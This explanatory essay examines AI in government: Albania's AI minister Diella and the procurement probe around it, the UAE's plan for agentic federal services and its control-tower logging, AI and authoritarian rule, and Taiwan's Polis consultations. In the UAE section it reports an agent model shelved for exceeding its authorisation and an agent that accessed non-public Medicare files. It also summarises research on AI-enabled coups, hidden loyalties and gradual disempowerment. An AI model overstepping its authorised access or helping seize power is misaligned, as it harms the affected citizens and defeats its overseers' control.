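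The prosecutors suspect that AKSHI officials rigged tenders for a criminal group, which won contracts worth tens of millions of euros and allegedly paid bribes for them. Several businessmen and a senior police officer are also suspects. Members of the group are accused of abducting a technology businessman to make him withdraw from a tender, according to Spain's El País. The authorities have frozen more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. Karçanaj has since left the agency, and a court has ordered her to report to the prosecutors, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*. The investigation continues, and the accusations remain unproven.

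Migena Schroeder, a businesswoman who took part in several tenders, testified to prosecutors in January 2026 that she believed officials had settled some results in advance, that firms did not deliver what their contracts specified, and that she was pressured not to object. Investigators are still checking her claims, according to NOA's *AKSHI, dëshmia që trondit. Biznesmenia flet për "pishinën me peshkaqenë"* (2026).

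Nobody has reported evidence that anyone used Diella to rig a contract, and EFE says so explicitly. Several newspapers still suggested otherwise. The Uruguayan headline says the minister ended up "involved" in the tender scheme, although the article beneath it says the opposite. In Paraguay, ABC Color ran the same agency report as *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), a scandal that "splashes" Diella. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes further and calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The known facts do not support this. Schroeder's account begins in 2021, more than three years before Diella existed, and Diella had no part in awarding contracts, so it could not have rigged one or stopped others from doing so.

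The investigation is still relevant to Rama's plan because even an incorruptible minister needs people to write its instructions, give it documents and keep its logs. Those duties belong to the agency whose former director is under investigation. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, told the Spanish newspaper El País that if the surrounding system lacks integrity, AI may become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse.

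### Who answers for a wrong award

The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped someone commit fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. The presidential decrees that appointed the government made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, but the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, according to EFE.

Thirty-nine Democratic Party members of parliament challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, arguing that the president had invented a ministerial structure that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. The court ruled on 8 October 2026, almost thirteen months after the decrees, and published its reasons on 9 November. A majority rejected the request without deciding its merits. It held that the decrees addressed only the prime minister and set no general rule that the court could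 review in the abstract. The members of parliament also lacked standing to bring a dispute about the powers of state bodies, since no power of their own was at stake, as 24 ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) explains.

The court considers Diella a program without legal personality that helps to process data, not a minister. It adds that technology cannot create, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body to which the law gives that power. Institutions that use AI need a clear legal basis, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

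Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the merits, because a minister must be a human being who takes political and legal responsibility, which makes calling software a minister more than a matter of image. Another judge agreed with the outcome but warned that the majority had ruled on questions nobody had asked, which might prevent people from raising them in later cases. In Albania, a challenge to an AI system's part in awarding contracts may have to wait until a firm loses a contract, whereas Dutch organisations could challenge SyRI without first finding a victim.

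Under the judgment, the official with the legal power to award a contract is accountable for it, which answers the opposition's question on paper. In practice, her position could be awkward. Suppose 12 firms each submit 400 pages, and the software ranks them within a minute. If she accepts the ranking and the contract goes badly, she can point to the software, but if she chooses another firm and it goes badly, she may have to explain her choice to a prosecutor. The more the country worries about corruption, the safer it is for her to agree with the software every time. The software would then in effect choose the winners, while she remained legally responsible.

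Rama's responsibility is political, and voters can remove him. But his party won its fourth election in a row in 2025, and few people vote because of one tender. A parliamentary majority can also shield its ministers. The special prosecutors accused Belinda Balluku, Rama's deputy, of breaching equal treatment in public tenders. The accusation, also unproven, is separate from the AKSHI case. The Constitutional Court suspended her from office in February 2026, and Rama refused to let parliament lift her immunity, as Spain's El País reported.

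Outsiders know little about how the system would work. The government had not published any details when AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* examined the plan. Antena 3's *Albania a creat un „ministru AI" anticorupție* cites a New York Times report saying that Diella's activity can be audited. But an auditor would have to rely on AKSHI's records unless the system also sends a copy to someone outside the agency's control.

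Losing bidders can already complain to the Public Procurement Commission, which can suspend a tender. It kept one of AKSHI's own contracts, worth up to €7.7 million, on hold after a bidder complained and the agency had not made all the changes the commission wanted, according to Radio Nacional's *KPP mban të pezulluar tenderin 7.7 mln euro të sistemit të fiskalizimit*. To challenge a machine's ranking this way, a bidder would need her scores, the weight of each criterion and the version of the software that calculated the scores. She can recalculate the scores if they follow from a published formula, but if a language model grades the quality of the bids, she can only argue that it should have graded hers higher. The commission would then need people who can judge the bids without the model, and those people could have evaluated the bids originally.

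### The minister without cousins

Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* (2025) quotes Rama calling Albania "a country of cousins" and defending Diella because "she has no cousins". In a small country, an honest official may well know somebody at every firm that bids, and people will suspect favouritism whichever firm wins. The portal partly supports Rama's argument, since Albanians used to bribe clerks to get documents and appointments quickly, and applying online removes the clerk.

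Awarding a contract is harder than issuing a certificate, because someone first has to decide what the state wants. In an invented tender for hospital scanners, Firm A bids €1 million and scores 60 out of 100 for quality, while Firm B bids €1.25 million and scores 90. The lowest bid gets 100 points for price and the other gets proportionally fewer, so A gets 100 and B gets 80. Which firm wins depends on how much weight price carries relative to quality.

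| Weight of price | Weight of quality | Firm A | Firm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 88 | 83 | A |
| 60% | 40% | 84 | 84 | Tie |
| 50% | 50% | 80 | 85 | B |

An official whose cousin owns firm B can get impartial software to select that firm by setting the weight of price below 60%. Requiring a certificate that only firm B holds would work even better. If the group in the AKSHI case did abduct a competitor, software would not have helped him, because it can compare only the bids it receives. It also cannot detect whether the winner later delivers cheaper scanners than it promised unless somebody inspects them at the hospital.

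The example also illustrates Schmidt and Sorota's argument that algorithms can optimise but cannot choose between values. Even if nobody in the hospital is related to a supplier, somebody has to decide whether better scanners are worth another €250,000, which could pay for several nurses. Past contracts show what earlier officials preferred, but not whether they were right. A model trained on Albania's past awards might also learn to favour firms that won through connections.

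Their other objection, that citizens have nobody left to hold to account, is weaker against decision support than against a machine that awards contracts itself. Parliament could fix the weights in a public law, software could calculate the scores, and officials could sign the awards. Rama would get much of the impartiality he wants, and citizens would know whom to blame for the weights. This works best for standard goods such as paper or fuel. A bridge, a payroll system and a school meal need different criteria, so somebody would still have to write them for each tender, and that person might favour relatives.

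A corrupt firm that wants contracts from 50 ministries and councils must now find a willing official in each. If one AI system scored the bids for all of them, the firm might only need to influence the few people who maintain it. It might not need an insider at all if it learned which phrases raise a bid's score.

### What has reduced corruption elsewhere

Research on procurement favours less dramatic remedies than an AI minister. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken reported an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut the share of money that went missing by about 8 percentage points. Involving more villagers in monitoring had little effect on average. This is evidence for using outside inspectors rather than relying on villagers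 alone.

Putting tenders online can also help, though not always by lowering prices. Sean Lewis-Faupel and colleagues studied public works in India and Indonesia in *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (2016). Prices did not fall, but roads in India got better and projects in Indonesia finished with less delay, apparently because good firms from other regions began to win. Openness also helped in *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement* (2020), a study of more than 3.5 million European contracts by Monika Bauhr and colleagues. Tenders with a single bidder, which the study used as a warning sign of corruption, became rarer when buyers published more information before the bidding closed. Publishing it afterwards did much less, probably because competitors could no longer act on it.

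Competitors are useful monitors because they know the trade and lose money when somebody cheats them. But complaints cause delay, and the suspended AKSHI contract was for maintaining the system that about 125,000 taxpayers use to issue invoices. A complaint system also fails if bidders are afraid to use it, and Schroeder says she had reason to be afraid.

A tender in neighbouring Kosovo shows what software could add. The infrastructure ministry received bids of €167,750, €232,300 and €299,740 for a property survey, and signed with the highest bidder, at 99.91% of its advance estimate. The watchdog Democracy Plus found that the ministry had changed the requirements a week before the deadline, although bidders should have had at least ten days, and that some requirements could have restricted competition. It also criticised how the complaints body had handled the case, according to Telegrafi's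 *MIT-i pagoi 299 mijë euro për tenderin e pronave*. The lower bids may have had real defects, but a simple program could have flagged the late change, the rejected cheaper bids and the price almost equal to the estimate to an auditor before anyone signed.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a screening program flags 40 of them along with 95 honest ones. Auditors who examine the 135 flagged tenders can find 40 rigged ones, while 135 chosen at random would contain about 7. If the program cancelled every tender it flagged, it would stop 95 honest purchases to prevent 40 dishonest ones. Human review avoids most of that damage if the reviewers don't work for the office that wrote the tender.

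Corruption may not be the largest source of waste. In *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (2009), Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti compared what Italian public bodies paid for the same standard goods. They attributed 83% of the waste to causes that brought the officials no benefit, such as lack of skill or cumbersome rules. If Albania is at all similar, software that showed each buyer what other offices had paid for the same printer might save more money than an incorruptible minister, and the buyer would still make the decision.

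## The United Arab Emirates: AI agents in a state whose rulers are not elected

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its federal government's services and operations within two years. Emirati agencies already use agents for some routine tasks, whereas Diella, Albania's AI minister, has yet to work on a contract. Residents cannot vote out the country's hereditary rulers, so anyone affected by a bad automated rule has to rely on officials and judges whom those rulers appoint.

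The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven emirates. Their rulers form the Federal Supreme Council, which chooses one of its members as president every five years. By custom the ruler of Abu Dhabi becomes president and the ruler of Dubai becomes prime minister. Important decisions need five of the seven votes, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The rulers can therefore restrain one another, but citizens cannot vote them out, so the country fails Popper's removal test.

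The UAE also has a partly elected advisory body, the Federal National Council. The rulers appoint 20 of its 40 members and choose which citizens may vote for the other 20. In 2023 about 399,000 citizens were eligible to vote, in a country of some 10 million people, roughly nine in ten of them foreigners. The council debates draft federal laws, suggests amendments and questions ministers, but it cannot dismiss them, and the rulers can enact laws over its objections. In 2011, 133 people petitioned for a fully elected council with real legislative power. The authorities arrested five activists within weeks, and in 2013 a court convicted 69 people, many of them advocates of political reform, of plotting against the government.

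### The plan

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, announced the programme on 23 April on the instructions of the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan. It promised AI agents "for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to the state news agency WAM's report *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), the president's brother Sheikh Mansour oversees the work, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt the technology.

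In May the Cabinet had each ministry form a team under its minister. The teams set their own targets and choose their own progress indicators, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026). Two central offices aim higher than 50%. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs plans to convert 75% of its operations, services and specialised functions, and Sheikh Mansour wants the same share of services at the Presidential Court, which he chairs. Zawya lists four stages, apparently for the ministry's plan: assessing readiness, training staff, piloting and launching specialised agents, and full rollout.

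On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, on which ministries will develop and run their agents. Besides the 50% target, the strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees, keep at least 90% of agents on secure government infrastructure, and cut the time government operations take by at least half. It also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%, as WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports. Two days later the government named the first 17 technology partners for FedAI, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap* (2026).

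The accuracy target is hard to interpret. If a tenth of a ministry's decisions contain errors, removing 90% of the errors would leave 1% of decisions wrong, which would be impressive. But the ministry could not raise its share of correct decisions by 90%, because that share is already 90%. Under either reading, it would first have to measure how often it is wrong today.

### What the agents decide

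Official descriptions of the agents' powers differ. In April the prime minister wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. By August the programme's guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). In November The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) described the strategy as one for "assistive AI". The government may have become more cautious, but part of the difference is probably translation. Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026) uses both "agentic" and "assistive" for the same project.

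The announcements about particular systems are more informative.

| System or task | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Helps staff with purchasing procedures | Officials |
| Tax auditing agent | Checks data and supports tax reviews | Apparently officials |
| Cabinet AI Advisor | Uses 32 assistants to assess policies and draft recommendations | Ministers |
| Mira, from March 2027 | Takes requests in ordinary language and handles transactions across departments | Unclear |
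| Simple document renewals | May complete the renewal | Software, in some cases |
| AutoGov in Abu Dhabi | Renews certain licences before they expire | Software |
| Decisions that affect a person's livelihood | No agent may decide | People |

The government launched its first four agents in May, including the procurement and tax agents. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) describes all four mainly as help for staff. According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026), the Cabinet AI Advisor also only makes recommendations, but it makes them on every subject it analyses, and it monitors how ministries carry out the decisions. Most of the named federal systems are therefore decision support, at least as officially described.

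In October, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, said officials had examined all government services and concluded that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk of a mistake was too high in the other 30%. He also called decisions that affect a person's livelihood a "red line", according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. But he said this at a conference, and Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026) quotes him as adding "especially at this point", so this limit may change.

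The red line is also difficult to draw. Mira will first focus on work permits, passports, health care and education. An agent that approves a foreign worker's routine permit renewal does him no harm, but if it refuses, he may lose his job and his right to stay. The red line would make sense if software could approve such applications and only a person could refuse them, though officials have not described it that way. That person would also need a deadline, since leaving an application unanswered can do as much harm as refusing it.

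If 30% of services are too risky to convert, ministries have to convert about 71% of the rest to reach half of the total. An office that aims for 75% would have to convert some services that are too risky, unless its own work is safer than average. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs helps to prepare policies and legislation, and that work doesn't seem safer than renewing passports.

### Targets and results

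The results published so far come mostly from individual emirates and measure how widely agencies use AI, not how well. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform processes 95% of requests with AI and has completed more than 1.9 million cases through conversation. Dubai's electricity and water authority says it made 16 of its 21 services autonomous in under 90 days, but 13 of those 16 rely on the same system for matching payments to accounts, so the achievement may be smaller than it sounds. WAM gives no error rates and no figure for progress towards the federal target. The clearest federal result is that about half of the employees had completed training by October.

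How close the government is to 50% depends on what it counts. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services. In 5, agents make decisions on their own; in another 20, they prepare files for staff; and in another 30, they answer questions. The ministry could truthfully report 5%, 25% or 55%. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the lender Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% was achievable if "AI-assisted" services counted, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas were much harder (Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*).

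A minister whose career depends on fast adoption, and whose team chooses the indicators, has a reason to prefer 55%. The prime minister could therefore learn less than he thinks about what the agents do, even though the minister doesn't need to lie and isn't in the danger that led Chinese officials to report false harvests under Mao.

### The government's case

The government mainly argues that residents will get what they need faster. In a speech in May, Al Gergawi said that AI gives people time for their families and businesses, and that it frees employees for better work instead of replacing them (WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026)). His ministry already ran around 140 AI assistants.

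This could matter most to the people with the least influence. A cleaner from Nepal may now lose half a day's pay to visit an office and pay a clerk to fill in a form she can't read. If Mira works in her language at midnight, identifies which documents the ministry already has and renews her permit correctly, it improves her life more than a seat on the advisory council would.

Rulers who don't face elections can also correct bad service quickly when they want to. In 2019 Sheikh Mohammed had inspectors evaluate 600 government service centres, published the names of the five best and five worst, and ordered the managers of the worst five replaced immediately. Few elected prime ministers would dismiss local managers so fast. The government reports 92% customer satisfaction with priority services. But long queues embarrass the government and benefit nobody in power. A rule that saves money by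 refusing foreigners, or one that helps the police watch critics, would be a much harder test of the rulers' willingness to make corrections.

Whether humans lead, as claimed, depends on how much time and authority they have. Al Olama compared agents to bank staff, whose transactions need approval at different levels depending on the risk. But a bank's checker can refuse to sign, and she isn't judged by how many payments she approves. If Emirati officials have to show rapid adoption, they may approve what the agent proposes even where they are formally in charge.

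### Can the government watch its own agents?

Every federal AI agent must connect to what Al Olama calls a control tower, which logs the agent's actions and reasoning. Other agents and human auditors check the logs continuously. This is a serious safeguard, and Robodebt had no equivalent.

Nobody could read every log, but a sample may be enough. Federal entities completed more than 308 million digital transactions in the past year, according to The National. If agents handled half of these, a random 1% would be about 1.54 million. An auditor who works 1,700 hours a year and spends five minutes on each case could check about 20,000, so the government would need roughly 75 auditors. An error that affected one case in 10,000 would appear about 154 times in the sample. The auditors would recognise it only if they could find out what was true in each case. The log may contain only the information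 the agent acted on, so they might have to phone the person affected.

Agents that audit other agents are cheaper but may make the same mistakes, particularly if the same company supplied the underlying model. FedAI lets ministries reuse each other's software, which saves money but makes them more likely to make the same errors. Officials plan to use agents for internal audit, among other areas, according to Zawya's *UAE Government holds agentic AI workshop with participation of 50 federal entities*.

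Current agents do not reliably stay within their instructions. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because in internal tests it did not consistently keep to what it was authorised to do. The same month, SBS News reported that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent got into the systems of Services Australia, which pays benefits, in June, but Services Australia learned of it only in September, after OpenAI notified it (McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*). McMullen, who has an interest in the matter because her company sells identity technology, concludes that governments should hold their own records and be able to withdraw an agent's authority everywhere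 at once.

The Emirati control tower meets part of this requirement, since the government holds the logs. The logs protect residents only if somebody outside the responsible ministry can read and act on them, and neither Gulf News nor Khaleej Times mentions such access. It is also unclear who promised to accept responsibility. Gulf News quotes Al Olama as saying that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for the harm it does to a citizen. WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes almost the same words to Gabon's digital economy minister, who sat on the same panel.

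### How a resident could get a wrong rule changed

Suppose the immigration system rejects a renewal whenever the name on a worker's contract is spelled differently from the name on his passport. Ravi, a delivery driver, appears as "Krishnan" on one and "Krishnen" on the other, so his renewal fails. So do the renewals of several thousand other people whose names were transliterated from another alphabet.

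Under the government's August design guide, an agent should explain each step to Ravi, get his approval before acting, let him object or correct mistakes, and pass unusual cases to an employee. A competent employee could settle Ravi's case that afternoon. But as Khaleej Times and WAM describe the guide, it doesn't specify who rules on an objection, by when, or whether Ravi may keep working in the meantime. It covers service design and gives him no evident right that a court would enforce.

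Ravi has some legal rights, but they are poorly suited to automated government. A 2021 data protection law lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them, but it exempts government bodies that process personal data. He generally has 60 days to ask a court to annul the refusal. An annulment would help only him, much as Australian tribunals cancelled individual debts but left Robodebt in place. He might also lose his right to stay before the court decided.

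Changing the rule is harder still. Ravi can't vote, and members of the Federal National Council can question a minister about the rule but can't repeal it. A journalist could write about it, but a 2021 cybercrime law punishes publishing false news, or news that contradicts official announcements, with at least a year in prison. Ravi's best chance is to persuade the ministry that the rule is a technical fault. If the minister agrees, programmers might fix it for everyone within a day, much sooner than Australia fixed Robodebt. If the minister thinks the rule is useful, Ravi can't make him change it.

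In *Beware of Government by AI*, Gabriela Ramos and Emilija Stojmenova Duh call the Emirati plan reckless. Their examples include a migrant worker who loses his legal status because software can't read his employer's documents. They warn that agents spread errors before anybody notices, that a long chain of automated steps makes the cause hard to find, and that people have to prove their innocence. They overstate software's role in the Dutch childcare scandal. Arkansas is a better example. An algorithm there replaced nurses in deciding how much home care disabled people received, and some people abruptly lost between a fifth and half of their care. Courts eventually stopped the system.

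Advisers who work with Gulf governments describe a similar gap more politely. Aben Pagar, a consultant at Konexo, says that rules for AI in the region are often clearer in strategy documents than in daily practice. He also says that people should be able to challenge decisions where necessary (Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*).

### Does AI cure a dictator's ignorance?

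The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018) that AI may remove an old weakness of dictatorships. He attributes the success of twentieth-century democracies partly to the way they spread information and decisions among many people. The Soviet Union collected information in Moscow, where nobody could process it fast enough. Because AI works better with more data, gathering it in one place could become an advantage. The political scientist Ian Bremmer similarly thinks that early digital communications helped citizens organise against the state, while mass data collection now helps the state control them.

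Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace disagree in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). They accept that AI helps a dictator process data but doubt that it gives him accurate information. A learning system needs feedback about its mistakes, and a government that punishes criticism gets little such feedback. The system then confirms what the rulers already believe, they act on its advice, and their actions produce more data of the same kind.

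An invented example shows how this could happen without anybody falsifying a record. A permit system wrongly refuses 500 citizens and 500 foreign workers. 200 of the citizens complain, but only 20 of the workers do, because they fear trouble with their employers. If the system learns from complaints, it will score its treatment of workers as ten times better. It might then apply the workers' rules to citizens, and if citizens become equally afraid to object, complaints will fall while the number of errors stays the same.

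Evidence on economic statistics supports both sides. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth with night-time lights seen from satellites. He estimated that dictatorships overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. People in such countries distort the numbers, as Farrell and his co-authors would expect. But satellite images can reveal the distortion, and a dictator who wants to know the truth can buy the same images.

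AI probably helps rulers more with questions that sensor data can settle, such as who attended a demonstration, than with questions that depend on people's honest answers, such as whether a benefit rule is fair. In *Nexus* (2024), Harari sees a danger to dictators because an AI system seeking power could manipulate one suspicious ruler more easily than a parliament, courts and a free press.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

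The best evidence that AI helps a government without elections stay in power comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They collected 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in an area, local officials bought significantly more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras.

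Finding out whether the purchases worked is harder. Places with more unrest buy more software, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause unrest. The researchers used the weather instead, because more people protest when it is good and local officials can't control it. Suppose good weather normally raises the number of protests in a district from 10 to 14. If it raises them only from 10 to 11 in a similar district with much more facial recognition, the technology has probably discouraged people. The researchers found that good weather did add less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology.

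They also found that in the two years after winning a contract, a firm developed about 49% more software products than before, including products for private customers. Political control and a successful AI industry can therefore support each other.

The study doesn't fully isolate the technology's effect, because a district that buys cameras may also become more repressive in other ways that the researchers can't measure. The data on unrest come from news reports, so if surveillance also frightened witnesses and reporters, the study would exaggerate the effect. It's also unclear how far the results apply to the UAE, which has far less public protest to suppress.

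Preventing protests also deprives rulers of information. In *Regularizing Rioting* (2013), Peter Lorentzen argued that China's leaders tolerated small local protests partly because the protests revealed corrupt officials and serious grievances. Cameras that deter people from protesting make rulers safer but less informed, so Harari and his critics may both be right.

### Rulers who need fewer people

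Even the most powerful rulers have needed people to carry out their orders, and those people don't always obey. In August 1991, leading Soviet officials attempted a coup in Moscow and wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

The fewer officials a ruler needs, the less likely it is that one of them will expose an unlawful order. Suppose an order needs the help of 1,000 officials, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. If software takes over most of their tasks and only 50 officials are needed, the chance falls to 22%. Fear makes officials' choices less independent than this calculation assumes, and a leak achieves little if no newspaper will print it.

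Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could take control of a state, even an established democracy, if AI systems replaced the people whose cooperation it would otherwise need. They say the risk is higher if AI systems are loyal to a leader instead of the law, if systems have loyalties that nobody detects, or if only a few people have access to the most capable systems. They recommend independent audits of AI systems, access to the systems for several branches of government, and rules that require the systems to refuse to help anyone take power unlawfully.

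One objection is that human refusal has been a weak safeguard. Chinese officials collected grain from starving villages, and dictators have usually found willing police. An AI system that always refused unlawful orders might protect people better than a frightened clerk, although this helps little where the ruler can change the law. Others doubt that AI will soon replace soldiers and police, because those jobs require moving about and using force. Officers who can refuse a murderous order can also overthrow an elected president, as happened in Chile, so reducing their power has some advantages.

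The Emirati rulers already govern, so they don't need a coup, but AI agents could make them harder to resist. At present the programme mostly covers permits, purchases and customer service, and the government is training its 80,000 federal employees, not dismissing them. If the government later needs far fewer employees, fewer people will be able to see what it does and object.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose influence without anyone planning it. They suggest that states have served their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, governments can ignore people more easily. Each replacement of people with AI may be sensible on its own, and a ministry or company that declines to automate may fall behind its rivals. By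 the time people want to reverse this, they may have lost much of the bargaining power they would need.

Oil-rich states offer a rough test, because they can finance themselves without taxing most citizens. Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for more oil to make a country less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and remained one. If AI reduced a democracy's need for its people's work, it might similarly keep its elections and tax the owners of AI systems.

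The UAE itself complicates the argument. Its citizens pay no personal income tax and have little political power, yet the state gives many of them housing and secure jobs. A government can therefore treat people generously without needing their taxes, though they cannot force it to continue. The economy depends heavily on foreign workers, but this has not given them a vote. People gain influence from being needed only if they can collectively refuse to work. The UAE banned strikes and independent trade unions long before AI agents arrived, and an employer can replace one worker with another from abroad.

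## Software that helps citizens decide: vTaiwan, Polis and the Habermas Machine

In the summer of 2015, Taiwan's government asked the public how it should regulate Uber, and used a program called Polis to find out what taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers agreed on. Polis did not propose policies. Officials and legislators wrote the rules, and Taiwan's voters, unlike residents of the United Arab Emirates, could vote out the government responsible.

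### Taiwan's dispute over Uber

In spring 2014, protesters occupied Taiwan's parliament for about three weeks over a trade agreement with China. The government then asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, for a better way to consult people about new laws. The volunteers built vTaiwan, which combines online discussion with public meetings. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, reports in *vTaiwan* that staff from the agencies that could change a policy have to take part. Taiwan has used the process on about thirty issues, according to Participedia.

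Uber's drivers carried passengers in their own cars without taxi licences. vTaiwan asked whether the service needed to obey the same laws as taxi and car rental companies. *Sorting a Public?*, a critical study of the consultation by Moats and Tseng, reports that 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 comments over about four weeks. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports 3,000 participants. The lower figure is more reliable because it comes from the voting data.

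The participants formed two groups, broadly for and against Uber. Both wanted Uber drivers to carry liability insurance, thought safety and fair regulation mattered, and agreed that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve ordinary taxis. *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, a translated account, reports 95% agreement on the last point. These points set the agenda for a public meeting on 27 August, which the organisers broadcast live.

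The rules took much longer. In December 2015 the transport ministry sent the cabinet a draft policy that would no longer require pre-booked taxis to be yellow, the Taipei Times (2016) reported. Voters replaced the government the following month. The new government published its rules for app-booked taxis in October 2016 and said it would keep penalising unlicensed Uber cars, according to the Taipei Times (2016). In December the legislature raised the maximum fine for illegal passenger transport to NT$25 million (about US$780,000), the highest such fine in the world, according to Reuters' *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan* (2016). Uber complained that nobody had consulted it.

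Uber suspended its service in early 2017 and returned two months later in partnership with car rental companies. In June 2019 the ministry banned that arrangement too. Dozens of drivers protested and asked for more time (Taipei Times, 2019). Uber then agreed to work with licensed taxi fleets. By late November, 7,000 to 8,000 of its roughly 12,000 drivers had registered as taxi drivers (Taipei Times, 2019). Audrey Tang, a programmer who helped build vTaiwan and later became digital minister, says that Uber no longer undercuts taxi meters and that other taxis need not be yellow and can charge more at busy times. The same law lets people who care for the elderly in rural areas form cooperatives and sell rides through an app.

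It is hard to tell how much of this the consultation caused. Moats and Tseng say the ministry revised several clauses because of it, and the final rules resemble what participants agreed on. But the ministry had also studied the law in Malaysia and Singapore, and legislators from all parties supported the higher fines. Participants disagreed most with a comment that the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens need not give their opinions. Because the comment combined two claims, nobody can tell which of them people rejected.

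The consultation found common ground within a month, but the dispute lasted another four years. Krasodomski (2023) notes in *From risk to revolution* that vTaiwan has won much praise but few imitators.

### How Polis finds agreement

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the program they developed works:

1. An organiser asks an open question and enters a few opening statements.
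2. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of their own, but they can't reply to anyone else's.
3. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where somebody hasn't voted on a statement, it fills in the average vote on it. It leaves out people who have voted fewer than seven times.
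4. It condenses the table into a map on which people who vote alike are close together.
5. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
6. It scores each statement by how strongly every group agrees with it.

Schmidt and Sorota present vTaiwan as a model of AI that helps people govern themselves, but the mathematics behind it is older than most AI. Steps 4 and 5 use methods that *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) traces to papers from 1901 and 1967. Polis analyzes only the votes, not the wording of comments, so it worked in Chinese without changes.

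People can't reply to one another because Tang and the developers wanted to avoid the quarrels common on social media. Someone who dislikes a statement can only vote against it or write a better one. Participants see the map as they vote and start to write statements that both sides might support, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws*.

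The score in step 6 comes from two formulas:

estimated agreement in a group = (agreements + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

consensus score = estimated agreement in each group, multiplied across all groups

The added 1 and 2 prevent a few early votes from counting too much. A statement whose only vote is in favour gets (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2), or about 0.67, instead of 1.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on three statements, and Polis divides them into a group of 900 and a group of 100. In the large group, 855 people agree with statement X, which gives 856 ÷ 902 = 0.949. Only 5 people in the small group agree, which gives 6 ÷ 102 = 0.059. Multiplying the two gives X a score of about 0.06, although 86% of all participants agree with it.

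| Statement | Agreement in group of 900 | Agreement in group of 100 | Agreement overall | Polis score | Agreement in least favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
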